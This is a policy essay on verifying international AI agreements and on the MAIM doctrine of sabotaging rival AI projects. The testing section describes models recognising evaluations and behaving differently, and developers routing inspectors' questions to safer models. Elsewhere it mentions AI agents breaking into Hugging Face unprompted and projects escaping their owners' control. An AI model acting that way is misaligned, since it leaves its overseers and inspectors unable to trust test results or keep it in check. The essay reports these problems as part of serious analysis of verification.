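A technology can move from one group to another. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and were launched from well-known pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

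Vaynman co-wrote both studies, but they explain this success differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets. If the change in the rockets explains the success, a government that wants to be believed can build its facilities so that permitted work looks different from forbidden work, without waiting for better sensors.

Vaynman and Volpe forecast that AI will join drones and cyber weapons in the dead zone, but AI might not have qualified for their data, which leave out technologies that only improve other weapons. The forecast also concerns agreements that restrict military AI but allow civilian AI. A limit on the size of training runs applies to both, so inspectors don't have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could similarly have banned all mechanised vehicles in the 1930s, including civilian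 ones. That ban would have been easier to check but, like a training limit, would have sacrificed civilian benefits.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how much a simple distinction can help verification. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Nobody could mistake these missiles for civilian products, and once both sides had destroyed theirs, even one was a violation. But the missiles were small and mobile enough to hide from satellites, so the treaty needed inspections.

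The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States eventually decided that it couldn't accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about its radar and stealth technology. In the talks of 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to just one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

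According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. The two governments also agreed to end inspections after a set period, which limited what each could learn. Inspectors had a yes-or-no question to answer and used instruments that revealed little else, and AI verification needs similarly narrow questions and instruments.

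### Correct declarations and complete ones

A developer can deceive inspectors by describing its work falsely or by leaving some of it out. Inspectors therefore have to establish that a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared work is as described, and complete, meaning that there is no other work. Baker and colleagues divide this into four questions:

1. Did the developer do the work that it declared?
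2. Does that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do anything else?
4. Are there data centres, or large scattered groups of chips, that nobody declared?

A violator will cheat wherever it is least likely to get caught. If inspectors expose 90 per cent of violations at declared sites but find only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, they have about a 30 per cent chance of catching a determined violator.

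Iraq is the standard warning that a state's declaration may be incomplete. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq hid the extent of a programme that came very close to producing a bomb. Even with inspectors searching the country after the war, Iraq hid parts of that programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years. They came to light when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

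The opposite mistake came later. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, mostly at presidential palaces and sites of the office responsible for Saddam's security. Inspectors had good reason to visit the office's sites, because it was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But Saddam had reason to fear the inspections, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

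Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam's regime. That is hard to know, since the US government wanted him gone in any case. But the example counts against the rule Baker and colleagues suggest for AI, which treats every refusal of access as a sign of guilt. Such a rule is fair only if an innocent developer could let inspectors in without losing anything important.

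### Checking the work that a developer declares

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features on chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could answer all four questions alone. The hardware methods give the most precise information about declared work.

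One way to check a developer's account of how it trained a model is to repeat part of the training. The developer regularly saves the unfinished model during training. A verifier picks some of these saved copies at random, repeats the training from each one to the next saved copy using the declared code and data, and checks whether the results roughly match. As with the missiles under New START, 30 random checks would probably expose a developer that had falsified a tenth of its work. If the training consists of 1,000 such stretches, those checks take 3 per cent of the original computing work. A developer might still be able to fabricate results that pass, and catching this requires further tests.

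The verifier can't repeat the work without the model, data and code, so both sides have to trust the computers that do it. In one design that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and guards the chips to be sure the test is genuine, while the developer controls everything that leaves the building to be sure only a short answer gets out. Scher and Thiergart call the need for such mutually trusted computers "a tall order".

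Re-running shows that the declared work took place, but not what else the chips did. Power meters and other sensors can help to show that. Suppose a developer declares a run that should have taken 60 days on its chips, but the chips drew full power for 80. A quarter of their time is then unexplained. The readings reveal much less than code or weights would, but they are imprecise, and the developer can attribute the extra time to inefficient software. The verifier therefore has to know how fast the work could have gone, which researchers can't yet estimate well enough.

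A network tap copies a random sample of the data that passes between chips or servers, so the verifier can compare it with what the declared work should have produced. A tap can reveal secrets, and whoever makes it could design it to spy on or sabotage the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design, scan the devices, take apart a few chosen at random and keep them all off the internet.

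Scher and Thiergart see promise in a cruder method that requires no access to code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow each group only a slow connection to the outside. A limit of one megabyte a second would allow more than 100,000 words of text a second, so the chips could still serve customers. But training a large model across many groups requires repeatedly sharing updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, a single full update would take 23 days to send.

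This approach comes closest to the INF factory sensor, because it checks one thing and reveals very little else. It also deliberately makes two uses of the same technology look different, as happened unintentionally with Soviet rockets in the 1970s. Better ways of training across distant sites could make it less effective, since they reduce how much data the groups have to share.

Chips could also keep records of their own work. Secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software, and the chip can use a secret key to sign a certificate of which code and data produced a model. Confidential Computing lets two parties send encrypted material to a chip that will run only a program both have examined. A verifier can then test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test to the developer. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group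 that develops privacy technology.

Baker and colleagues think such features would give the clearest view of what chips do, but the features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in technologies of this kind, counting both its own and those of its competitor AMD. A government that owns the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory would be a far more capable attacker. The verifier also has to trust whoever designed and manufactured the chip, which would be hard for China if the chip is American, or for the United States if it is Chinese.

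Some designers would go further and make chips stop working unless they regularly receive a licence. This enforces an agreement as well as checking it, but it gives whoever issues the licences power over another country's AI industry. One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Finding what nobody declared

These checks are of little use if the chips are in a building inspectors don't know about. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Owners would register their AI chips, say where they are and report every sale. Inspectors would visit to count a random sample, and cameras would show whether any chips were removed. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, but millions of chips already exist, and nobody has tracked them centrally.

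A register reveals where data centres are, which an enemy could use as a list of targets. Citing Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Inspectors who only count chips need to see very little else, but they don't learn what the chips are doing.

Inspectors could also confirm a chip's location without a visit. If the chip answers a signal from a server within one millisecond, it can't be more than 150 km from the server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from another device.

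Even a small gap in the register matters. Suppose there are 10 million AI chips in the world and the register covers 99.9 per cent of them. The other 10,000 would be more than three times the 2,900 chips needed in the earlier example for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days. They might be broken or scattered among hundreds of owners, but no one could tell from the register alone.

Scher and Thiergart think that searching for secret data centres might work if the agreement only had to catch sites with more than about 50,000 chips. They expect that it would be too easy to build smaller sites in secret or to hide smaller numbers of AI chips among other computers. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 50,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, while the 2,900 chips needed for a $10^{25}$ FLOP training run in 100 days use only 4. In the same 100 days, 50,000 chips could do seventeen times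 as much training. So a search for buildings could support a limit on the largest models, but not a low limit that falls every year.

Katzke and Futerman are more confident, arguing that the United States could not hide a project to build superintelligence from China. Their view is compatible with the estimate above if such a project would be enormous. Both are judgements rather than results from trials in which one team hides a data centre and another looks for it. Such a trial would be worth running before any government relied on either view.

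Staff can expose a secret project that technical monitoring misses. Suppose each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year. A project with 20 people then has an 18 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one with 200 people has an 87 per cent chance. In reality a government would choose loyal staff and threaten informers, so the larger project could be much less likely to be exposed than this calculation suggests. Inspectors can also interview staff and compare their accounts, but this works only if the staff can't lie convincingly. To protect trade secrets, Baker and colleagues propose that whistleblowers report privately and only about violations.

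National intelligence agencies can also gather evidence from informers, intercepted messages and data on electricity use without the other side's consent. But a government that publishes evidence from spies may lose the source, and if it keeps the evidence secret, it may not persuade other countries that a violation took place.

### What is ready, and what it would cost

The time estimates in the table come from Scher and Thiergart, and the obstacles come from both them and Baker and colleagues. The "added security processor" is a small, separate chip sealed in a protective case with an existing AI chip. If anyone tampered with the case, the AI chip would stop working.

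| Method | How soon | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Now | Governments must agree to let inspectors in |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Soon, with little preparation | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Chip register | Within a year | Existing chips that nobody has tracked |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Better methods of distributed training |
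| Added security processor | Two to three years | Needs access to every chip and trust in the device |
| Secure features on new chips | At least two years, and over a year more to replace enough old chips | Weak security and untrusted suppliers |
| Re-running, network taps and power sensors | No firm date | Unsolved research problems and the need for trusted computers |

Scher and Thiergart made these estimates in November 2024. The estimates are best read as the time needed once the work is funded, because Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that many of the technologies still had not been built or stress-tested.

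The two reports agree on most of the obstacles, but Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the hardware methods until there has been substantial research. I think Baker and colleagues' view is the safer guide for rules about what chips do. If inspectors make up for a missing device by looking at code and data themselves, they see what a developer most wants to hide, and the agreement may fail for the reason Coe and Vaynman give. Access is a much better substitute for technology when a rule covers how many chips a country has and where they are.

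Replacing insecure chips could be extremely expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million new chips, roughly the number of data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Building the features into chips that customers would buy anyway would avoid most of that expense, but the agreement would have to wait for those chips. Adding devices to existing chips avoids both the expense and the wait, which is a strong reason to develop such devices first.

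Both reports draw on Baker's 2023 study for nuclear practices that AI inspectors could copy, such as shared monitoring of sensitive sites and escorts who stay with inspectors throughout a visit. Nuclear verification had decades to improve, whereas AI has received intense attention from policymakers only since 2023. Some of the delay in nuclear verification was political, though. The INF talks took seven years, and success depended on Soviet leaders deciding that their military's objections to inspections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting the country. Governments can't schedule such a change of mind, but they can develop and test verification instruments before it happens.

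### Why testing a model is weaker than weighing uranium

An agreement might limit what models can do instead of how much computing power goes into them. Inspectors would then have to test the models, which is much less conclusive than measuring nuclear material. Two competent teams that weigh the same container of uranium should get almost the same answer, and the amount needed for a bomb doesn't depend on how they measure it. A model's score depends on the wording of the questions, the tools it can use and how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may still succeed under a different test.

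Some researchers hope to settle the matter by looking inside models to work out how they produce their answers. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* points out that these methods are not yet mature enough to give evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

Inspectors also have to know that they are testing the right model. A developer could recognise the inspectors' questions and route those questions to a safer model. Confidential computing could confirm that the tested weights are the ones in use, if the chip is secure. But it would not reveal a model that the developer never declared.

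Tests may also mislead inspectors if the model recognises them and behaves differently. Suppose inspectors think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe model passes their test 95 per cent of the time and a dangerous one passes 20 per cent of the time, so a pass should raise their confidence that the model is safe to 83 per cent. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time, and then passes as often as a safe one, its overall pass rate rises to 57.5 per cent, and a pass should raise the inspectors' confidence to only 62 per cent.

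Repeating the test may not help. Inspectors can average out random errors by weighing uranium several times, but a model that detects one test may detect the next for the same reason. Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary use, or retrain a copy of the model to check for abilities it did not show in testing. Both methods require more access to the developer's data or to the model, which again risks exposing secrets.

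Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could do the testing and report only the result. This would protect secrets, but each government would first need to check that the system could be trusted, using the same uncertain methods. Until those methods improve, a passed test gives a rival only weak reassurance, although a failed one is still a good reason to stop a model.

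## Deciding whether to rely on threats of sabotage

A government that learns of a dangerous AI project in a rival country could threaten to sabotage it, even if it has no agreement to enforce and no inspectors to send. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a strategy around that threat and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data.

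### The threat and its steps

Hendrycks and his co-authors start with what a state would fear if a rival were close to building superintelligence. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of the system and endanger every country, including its own allies. Either prospect would give other states reason to stop the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors forecast that great powers will threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and they also advise governments to make the resulting standoff more stable.

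*Superintelligence Strategy* is most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A lead of a few months might then grow into one that nobody could close.

States could attack a rival's project in steps of increasing severity:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with the training, so that the model turns out worse than expected.
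3. Open cyberattacks disable the power or cooling of data centres.
4. Physical attacks destroy the data centres.
5. Wider hostilities threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Several measures are meant to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments would discuss in advance which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would not protect them so heavily that it alarmed rivals. They would also allow some inspection of their projects, which would help an attacker avoid hitting a data centre that only serves consumers.

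The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two ideas work quite differently. Under MAD, each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to bring dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response hits | The attacker's country | The AI project, then other targets if necessary |
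| How it deters | By punishment | Mainly by making the project fail |
| What must stay vulnerable | Each side's population | Each side's AI projects |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM will hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can move to a verifiable system of deterrence.

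Some of the criticism of MAIM applies to deterrence by punishment but not to prevention. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective, such as an unmistakable attack, a known attacker and weapons that survive a first strike, and find each missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these are requirements for retaliation. A state that destroys a project before it succeeds doesn't need to survive a surprise attack first, and the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who carried it out.

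However, the argument about attribution conflicts with another part of the plan. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited attacks to show the rival how worried the attacker is. A rival that doesn't know who attacked it, or mistakes the damage for a technical fault, won't learn this. It might also blame a government for something that AI agents did on their own, as in the attack on Hugging Face. So sabotage meant as a message can't stay anonymous, which makes retaliation more likely.

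### How often sabotage has to work

Suppose a state would gain 100 from a successful bid for dominance, lose 50 if others stopped the bid, and gain 10 by abstaining. Let $q$ be the chance that others detect the bid in time and stop it. The state abstains if

$$100(1-q) - 50q < 10,$$

which means that $q$ must be above 0.6. If rivals have a 70 per cent chance of detecting the bid and a 70 per cent chance of stopping one that they detect, $q$ is only 0.49. The bid is then worth 26.5, and the state makes it. To deter it, detection and sabotage would each have to work more than 77 per cent of the time.

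The required $q$ changes a great deal with the payoffs:

| Change to the example | Required $q$ |
|---|---:|
| No change | 0.60 |
| Success is worth 1,000 | 0.94 |
| A stopped bid leaves the state with 0 | 0.90 |
| A stopped bid costs the state 500 | 0.15 |
| Abstaining is worth −40 | 0.93 |
| Abstaining is worth −60 | No value is enough |

MAIM's argument assumes that superintelligence is an enormous prize, but the more convincing the case that it brings lasting dominance, the harder it is to deter a state from trying to build it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues more generally that the beliefs motivating a race also make a great-power war more likely.

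A threat of sabotage can deter a state only if being sabotaged would leave it worse off than halting voluntarily. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that the state loses its programme either way. If the two outcomes were equally bad, even a 99 per cent chance of sabotage wouldn't deter it, since it would lose nothing by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming methods. But slowing an undeterred state means attacking it, so a government that relies on this answer has to be ready for the consequences.

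A heavier penalty makes deterrence much easier in the calculation. But *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series whose authors speak only for themselves, warns that if sabotage can't guarantee that a project fails, the threat has to include attacks on other targets. This changes a fairly stable threat to block a project into a more dangerous threat to punish a country.

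The last two rows of the table concern a state that expects to suffer if it abstains, perhaps because it thinks its rival will build superintelligence instead. If it expects abstaining to be worse than having its project destroyed, even certain sabotage won't deter it. The threat must therefore be paired with an assurance that its rival will hold back too, which raises all the problems of making such a promise believable.

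### Stopping a project or delaying it

The calculation so far treats a bid as either stopped or successful, but *Refining MAIM* predicts that most sabotage would only delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. AI chips would be harder to destroy this way if they were of several types and belonged to different organisations. Their owners could also turn off the power once they noticed an attack.

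The essay gives a first-hand account of tabletop exercises in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Spying, cyberwarfare and bombing slowed development in both countries but never stopped it. The essay acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results depend on what the players and organisers assumed about sabotage. The exercises are still a useful warning, because a state that can recover from sabotage may keep trying. If rivals have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the state has a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

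A delay might be enough if it lets the rest of the world catch up. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay to American projects alone would have removed the lead. But if both countries delay each other by six months, as the players did, the gap stays the same.

### Whether a state would carry out the threat

A threat deters only if the rival expects the state to carry it out. Suppose the state would lose 1,000 if its rival came to dominate it and 2,000 in a war. Let $r$ be the chance that the rival's project will lead to the rival dominating the state if left alone.

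| Attack | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of causing a war | Worth carrying out if |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyberattack | 40% | 2% | $r$ > 10% |
| Missile strikes | 80% | 30% | $r$ > 75% |

A state would be willing to launch the cyberattack on fairly slight suspicion, so the threat is easy to believe. But even if detection is certain, the cyberattack has only a 40 per cent chance of stopping the rival in the first example, which is too low to deter it. Missile strikes could deter it if the chance of detection were above 75 per cent. The rival knows, however, that a sensible government would strike only when almost sure of the danger, and may expect to finish before then.

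Under MAIM, states would escalate one step at a time. Each attack shows that the attacker is serious, which could make the next threat easier to believe, but it also warns the victim to protect or move its remaining equipment.

The victim of sabotage can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might reasonably prefer the uncertain danger of American superintelligence to the risk of a nuclear war over a data centre. If the United States convinced China that it would retaliate, China's estimate of the chance that a cyberattack would lead to war might rise from 2 to 15 per cent. With the numbers above, China would then need to be 75 per cent sure of the danger before launching even a cyberattack.

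Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts the chance that the whole argument holds for a Chinese threat against the United States at about 25 per cent, the product of three estimates. The first is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, the paper gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down.

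Delaney's figures are personal guesses, and lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the overall figure to 15 per cent. They still help show that the plan needs three things to go right. They also suggest that a government would be unwise to assume either that sabotage will protect it or that its rivals will never attempt sabotage.

### Seeing a bid in time

MAIM requires each side to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither side will know this reliably. AI Frontiers also published the reply by Hendrycks, its editor-in-chief.

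Arnold's first concern is that chips and data centres are easier to track than improvements in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress could also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to interpret, or take place across many laboratories at once. Finally, spying can itself raise tensions, because a country that learns how far its rival has progressed may also learn how to overtake it.

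The resulting mistakes could be disastrous in either direction. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. They might also miss a new kind of model that needed few chips.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but an open threat of sabotage can make visibility worse. A developer that expects attacks has a stronger reason to hide its work, and Arnold expects states to spread false information to make their progress look slower than it is.

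A simple game shows why this matters. One state chooses between normal AI development and a bid for dominance, while its rival chooses whether to attack. The first number in each cell is the developing state's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Normal development** | 10, 0 | −10, −20 |
| **Bid for dominance** | 100, −200 | −50, −20 |

If the rival can't tell which choice the state has made, no pair of choices is stable. When the rival waits, the state does better by bidding, but a bid gives the rival reason to attack. When the rival attacks, the state does better with normal development, which gives the rival no reason to attack. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with the state bidding 10 per cent of the time and the rival attacking 69 per cent of the time. Nine in ten attacks therefore hit normal development that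 threatened nobody.

If the rival can see the state's choice before making its own, it attacks only if the state bids, so the state never bids and no attack takes place. Real intelligence lies somewhere between this case and one in which the rival can't see the choice at all. Because dangerous projects are rare, even a fairly accurate warning system could raise mostly false alarms, a problem inspectors could also face.

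How well threats of sabotage work also depends on the speed of AI progress. David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. If a government needs 60 days to recognise a recursion and 30 more to decide and attack, it could stop one that takes six months but not one that takes three weeks. Progress that is too slow might never give anyone a decisive lead, so MAIM works best when a rival is advancing fast enough to be frightening but there is still time to interrupt it.

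Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* argues that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't detect without inspections. A state could threaten the rival's other assets until the rival agreed to inspections, but that would be coercion based only on suspicion. Offering reciprocal inspections would be safer, and the threat could then help enforce the agreement.

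### Drawing a red line

States also have to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at intelligence recursion, for example when a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. Critics point out that companies could approach that line gradually, automating a little more of their research each month, so that no single step looked like grounds for an attack. Strategists call this "salami slicing".

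Salami slicing works best against a government that considers only whether the latest step deserves a response. If the government considers the total danger instead, it can still act once that danger passes a certain level. In the missile example, it would strike when $r$ rose above 75 per cent, even if the last step had added only one percentage point. But its rival can't see its estimate of $r$ and might exceed the threshold by accident.

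Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. No country has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, though the United States has never said exactly what it would do in response. Delaney adds that it is unclear what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the risk probably restrains Russia.

The examples show that vague threats can deter, but in those cases a pilot or hacker can recognise the action as provocative. An AI company that improves a coding assistant may not know that it has alarmed a foreign government, so ambiguity is more dangerous when threats concern ordinary research. *Refining MAIM* adds that models advance across many skills at once, so progress on commercially useful programming can also bring a recursion closer.

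The essay would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Crossing that line would be easier to observe, but enforcing it would sacrifice more of AI's benefits. The attacker's resolve would also be weaker, because few governments would risk a war over a new data centre, which poses much less immediate danger than an automated research programme.

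A smaller threat could be enough to deter a state from crossing an early line, though, because the state would gain less by crossing it. Suppose a successful violation is worth 30 instead of 100, while the other payoffs stay the same. The required $q$ falls from 0.6 to 0.25, so detection and sabotage that each work 70 per cent of the time would now deter the violation. Economic penalties might deter it as well as sabotage if they did the state as much harm.

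### Leaving data centres vulnerable

Sabotage also becomes less effective if states protect their AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney mention building data centres underground and spreading training across several sites. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that this would be practical soon. Frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury, security at most AI laboratories is poor, and replacing the best chips depends on fragile supply chains. A country that stopped to fix these problems might fall behind.

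In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr disputes how easy the targets would be, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He means destroying a national AI industry, while Hendrycks and Khoja mostly have in mind disrupting a frontier project that depends on a few very large sites. Both could be right, because a saboteur might set back the leading project while leaving the country able to start another.

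The dispute affects what governments should build. Under MAIM, they would leave their projects exposed, while Mazarr would have them conceal, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure so that no rival could gain by attacking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, and acknowledge that their strategy would not restrict the pace of AI progress.

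The nuclear precedent better supports Mazarr's position. MAD rested on weapons, such as those on submarines, that an enemy couldn't destroy in a first strike. Under MAIM, each side could easily attack what the other values most. However, a submarine is a threat only if its owner uses it, while a superintelligence project might become dangerous simply by succeeding or by escaping its owner's control. Protecting such projects from attack would remove one reason for war but wouldn't reduce that danger.

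Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival that hardens its projects despite repeated warnings would confirm its hostile intentions. But hardening would be weak evidence of hostility, because a peaceful country also wants to keep thieves and terrorists away from its models. If 80 per cent of aggressive governments and 60 per cent of restrained ones would harden their data centres, an observer who put the chance of aggression at 40 per cent should raise it only to 47 per cent after seeing a government do so.

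Low security also increases the risk of theft. If Chinese intelligence can get into an American laboratory to sabotage a model, other groups may be able to steal the weights. A developer would need defences that stopped criminals but not a major power, and it isn't clear that anyone could maintain such defences for long.

### When a preventive attack is likely

Other RAND researchers have studied whether states would attack at all. Burdette and Demelash (2025) compare three scenarios in which AGI might create pressure for a preventive war in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They think war is unlikely in absolute terms, though a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI seems more likely to them than one to prevent a monopoly.

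MAIM mainly addresses the less likely of these wars, in which laggards attack a leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, governments should worry at least as much about a leader that already has AGI and attacks others to keep them from getting it. A norm that permits sabotage could help such a leader justify its attack. The leader's advanced AI might also make it the best saboteur, so the vulnerability would no longer be mutual.

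Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark notes in his newsletter, Import AI, that the RAND work implies that persuading policymakers that powerful AI will change the world could make a preventive attack more likely. MAIM has the same difficulty, because a rival must fear superintelligence enough to threaten sabotage, but a government with that fear may not wait for the threat to work.

A RAND abstract reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty could strengthen the pressure on leaders to act early, or discourage them from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure. Mazarr thinks the second reaction fits present conditions. In his view, superintelligence will probably arrive through many small, uneven advances, so there will be no single moment at which one side faces defeat. He also reports that most accounts of Chinese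 official opinion describe a gradual competition, with little sense of an approaching disaster.

That would make a preventive war unlikely, but it would also leave MAIM with little deterrent force. If China saw no emergency, it would have no reason to bomb American data centres, and the US government would know that. If both governments later came to expect a sudden leap, the threat would become believable, but they would also be more tempted to strike first.

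### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

How badly a state needs to stop its rival depends partly on whether its own nuclear weapons would still protect it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, for instance with much better missile defences or cyberweapons. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any country could trust such a capability.

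Delaney explains some practical obstacles. States can keep their nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks. An attacker might use tiny drones to block missile launchers with small explosions, but the drones would be unlikely to disable all of them, and dozens of warheads could remain. The attacker would also have to finish before the other side realised what was happening.

Suppose a country has 500 warheads and a rival can disable each with 99 per cent probability. On average five would survive, and the chance that none would is below 1 per cent. Even if the probability were 99.9 per cent, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one survived. No sane leader would attack at those odds merely to gain an advantage.

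This assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently. A single flaw in a command system could disable many at once, and a superintelligent hacker would look for such a flaw. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) complains of a great deal of hype about how far military AI could transform deterrence. Scepticism about a complete disarming strike seems justified. But even a rise from 1 to 10 per cent in the estimated chance that its deterrent would fail might lead a government to put more weapons on alert or give local commanders more authority to fire them.

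Whether a threat to sabotage AI is credible under MAIM therefore depends partly on whether nuclear weapons remain reliable. If they do, a lagging country has less to fear from a rival's AI and less need to sabotage it, and attacking the rival's data centres would risk nuclear retaliation. If they are becoming unreliable, the laggard has more reason to attack, and to attack soon, while its own weapons still work. Its threat is most credible then, but a crisis would also be hardest to control.

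### When the threat would help

Threats of sabotage are most useful for enforcing limits that both sides already accept. Inspections can raise the chance of detecting a violation, and an early limit reduces what a violator could gain. A state also loses less by keeping to a limit if it knows its rival is doing the same. Shared dangers could make such limits easier to accept, as in Root's models.

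Both sides in the argument over MAIM give some support to this use. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, and *Refining MAIM* calls for lines that states can monitor. They disagree about how early to draw the line. An early line is safer for a government that wants deterrence to work, because it leaves time to investigate and try sanctions before anyone considers an attack.

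A threat of sabotage is likely to cause the conflict it is meant to prevent if the attacker has to guess how capable a secret project is, or if either side thinks it will soon lose its chance to strike. The threat is also dangerous when the target expects to be attacked even if it holds back, which can happen if its rival demands restraint while continuing to race, or keeps changing the conditions. The target then has reason to hide its projects and build faster, and perhaps to disable its rival's means of sabotage first.

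A government considering MAIM could test its plan before announcing anything by having some of its officials play the rival. Those officials should be able to say what they must avoid doing, how the other side would know that they had complied, and what they would receive in return. If they can't, the threat gives the rival no safe way to comply. Officials should also practise making decisions with incomplete evidence, and in some exercises the suspicious project should turn out to be harmless.

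For now, governments have better reason to prepare for sabotage than to rely on threatening it. Cyberattacks on AI projects are plausible even if nobody adopts the doctrine, and they could be hard to distinguish from crimes, faults or the actions of an AI agent. A government should therefore have a way to ask its rival what happened before it retaliates for a failed training run.

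## Keeping an AI incident from escalating between states

Such a question only helps if the rival government can find out the answer. In July 2026, OpenAI took about nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though it held the records. A government that suspects a foreign attack on its hospitals or power grid may decide how to respond much sooner.

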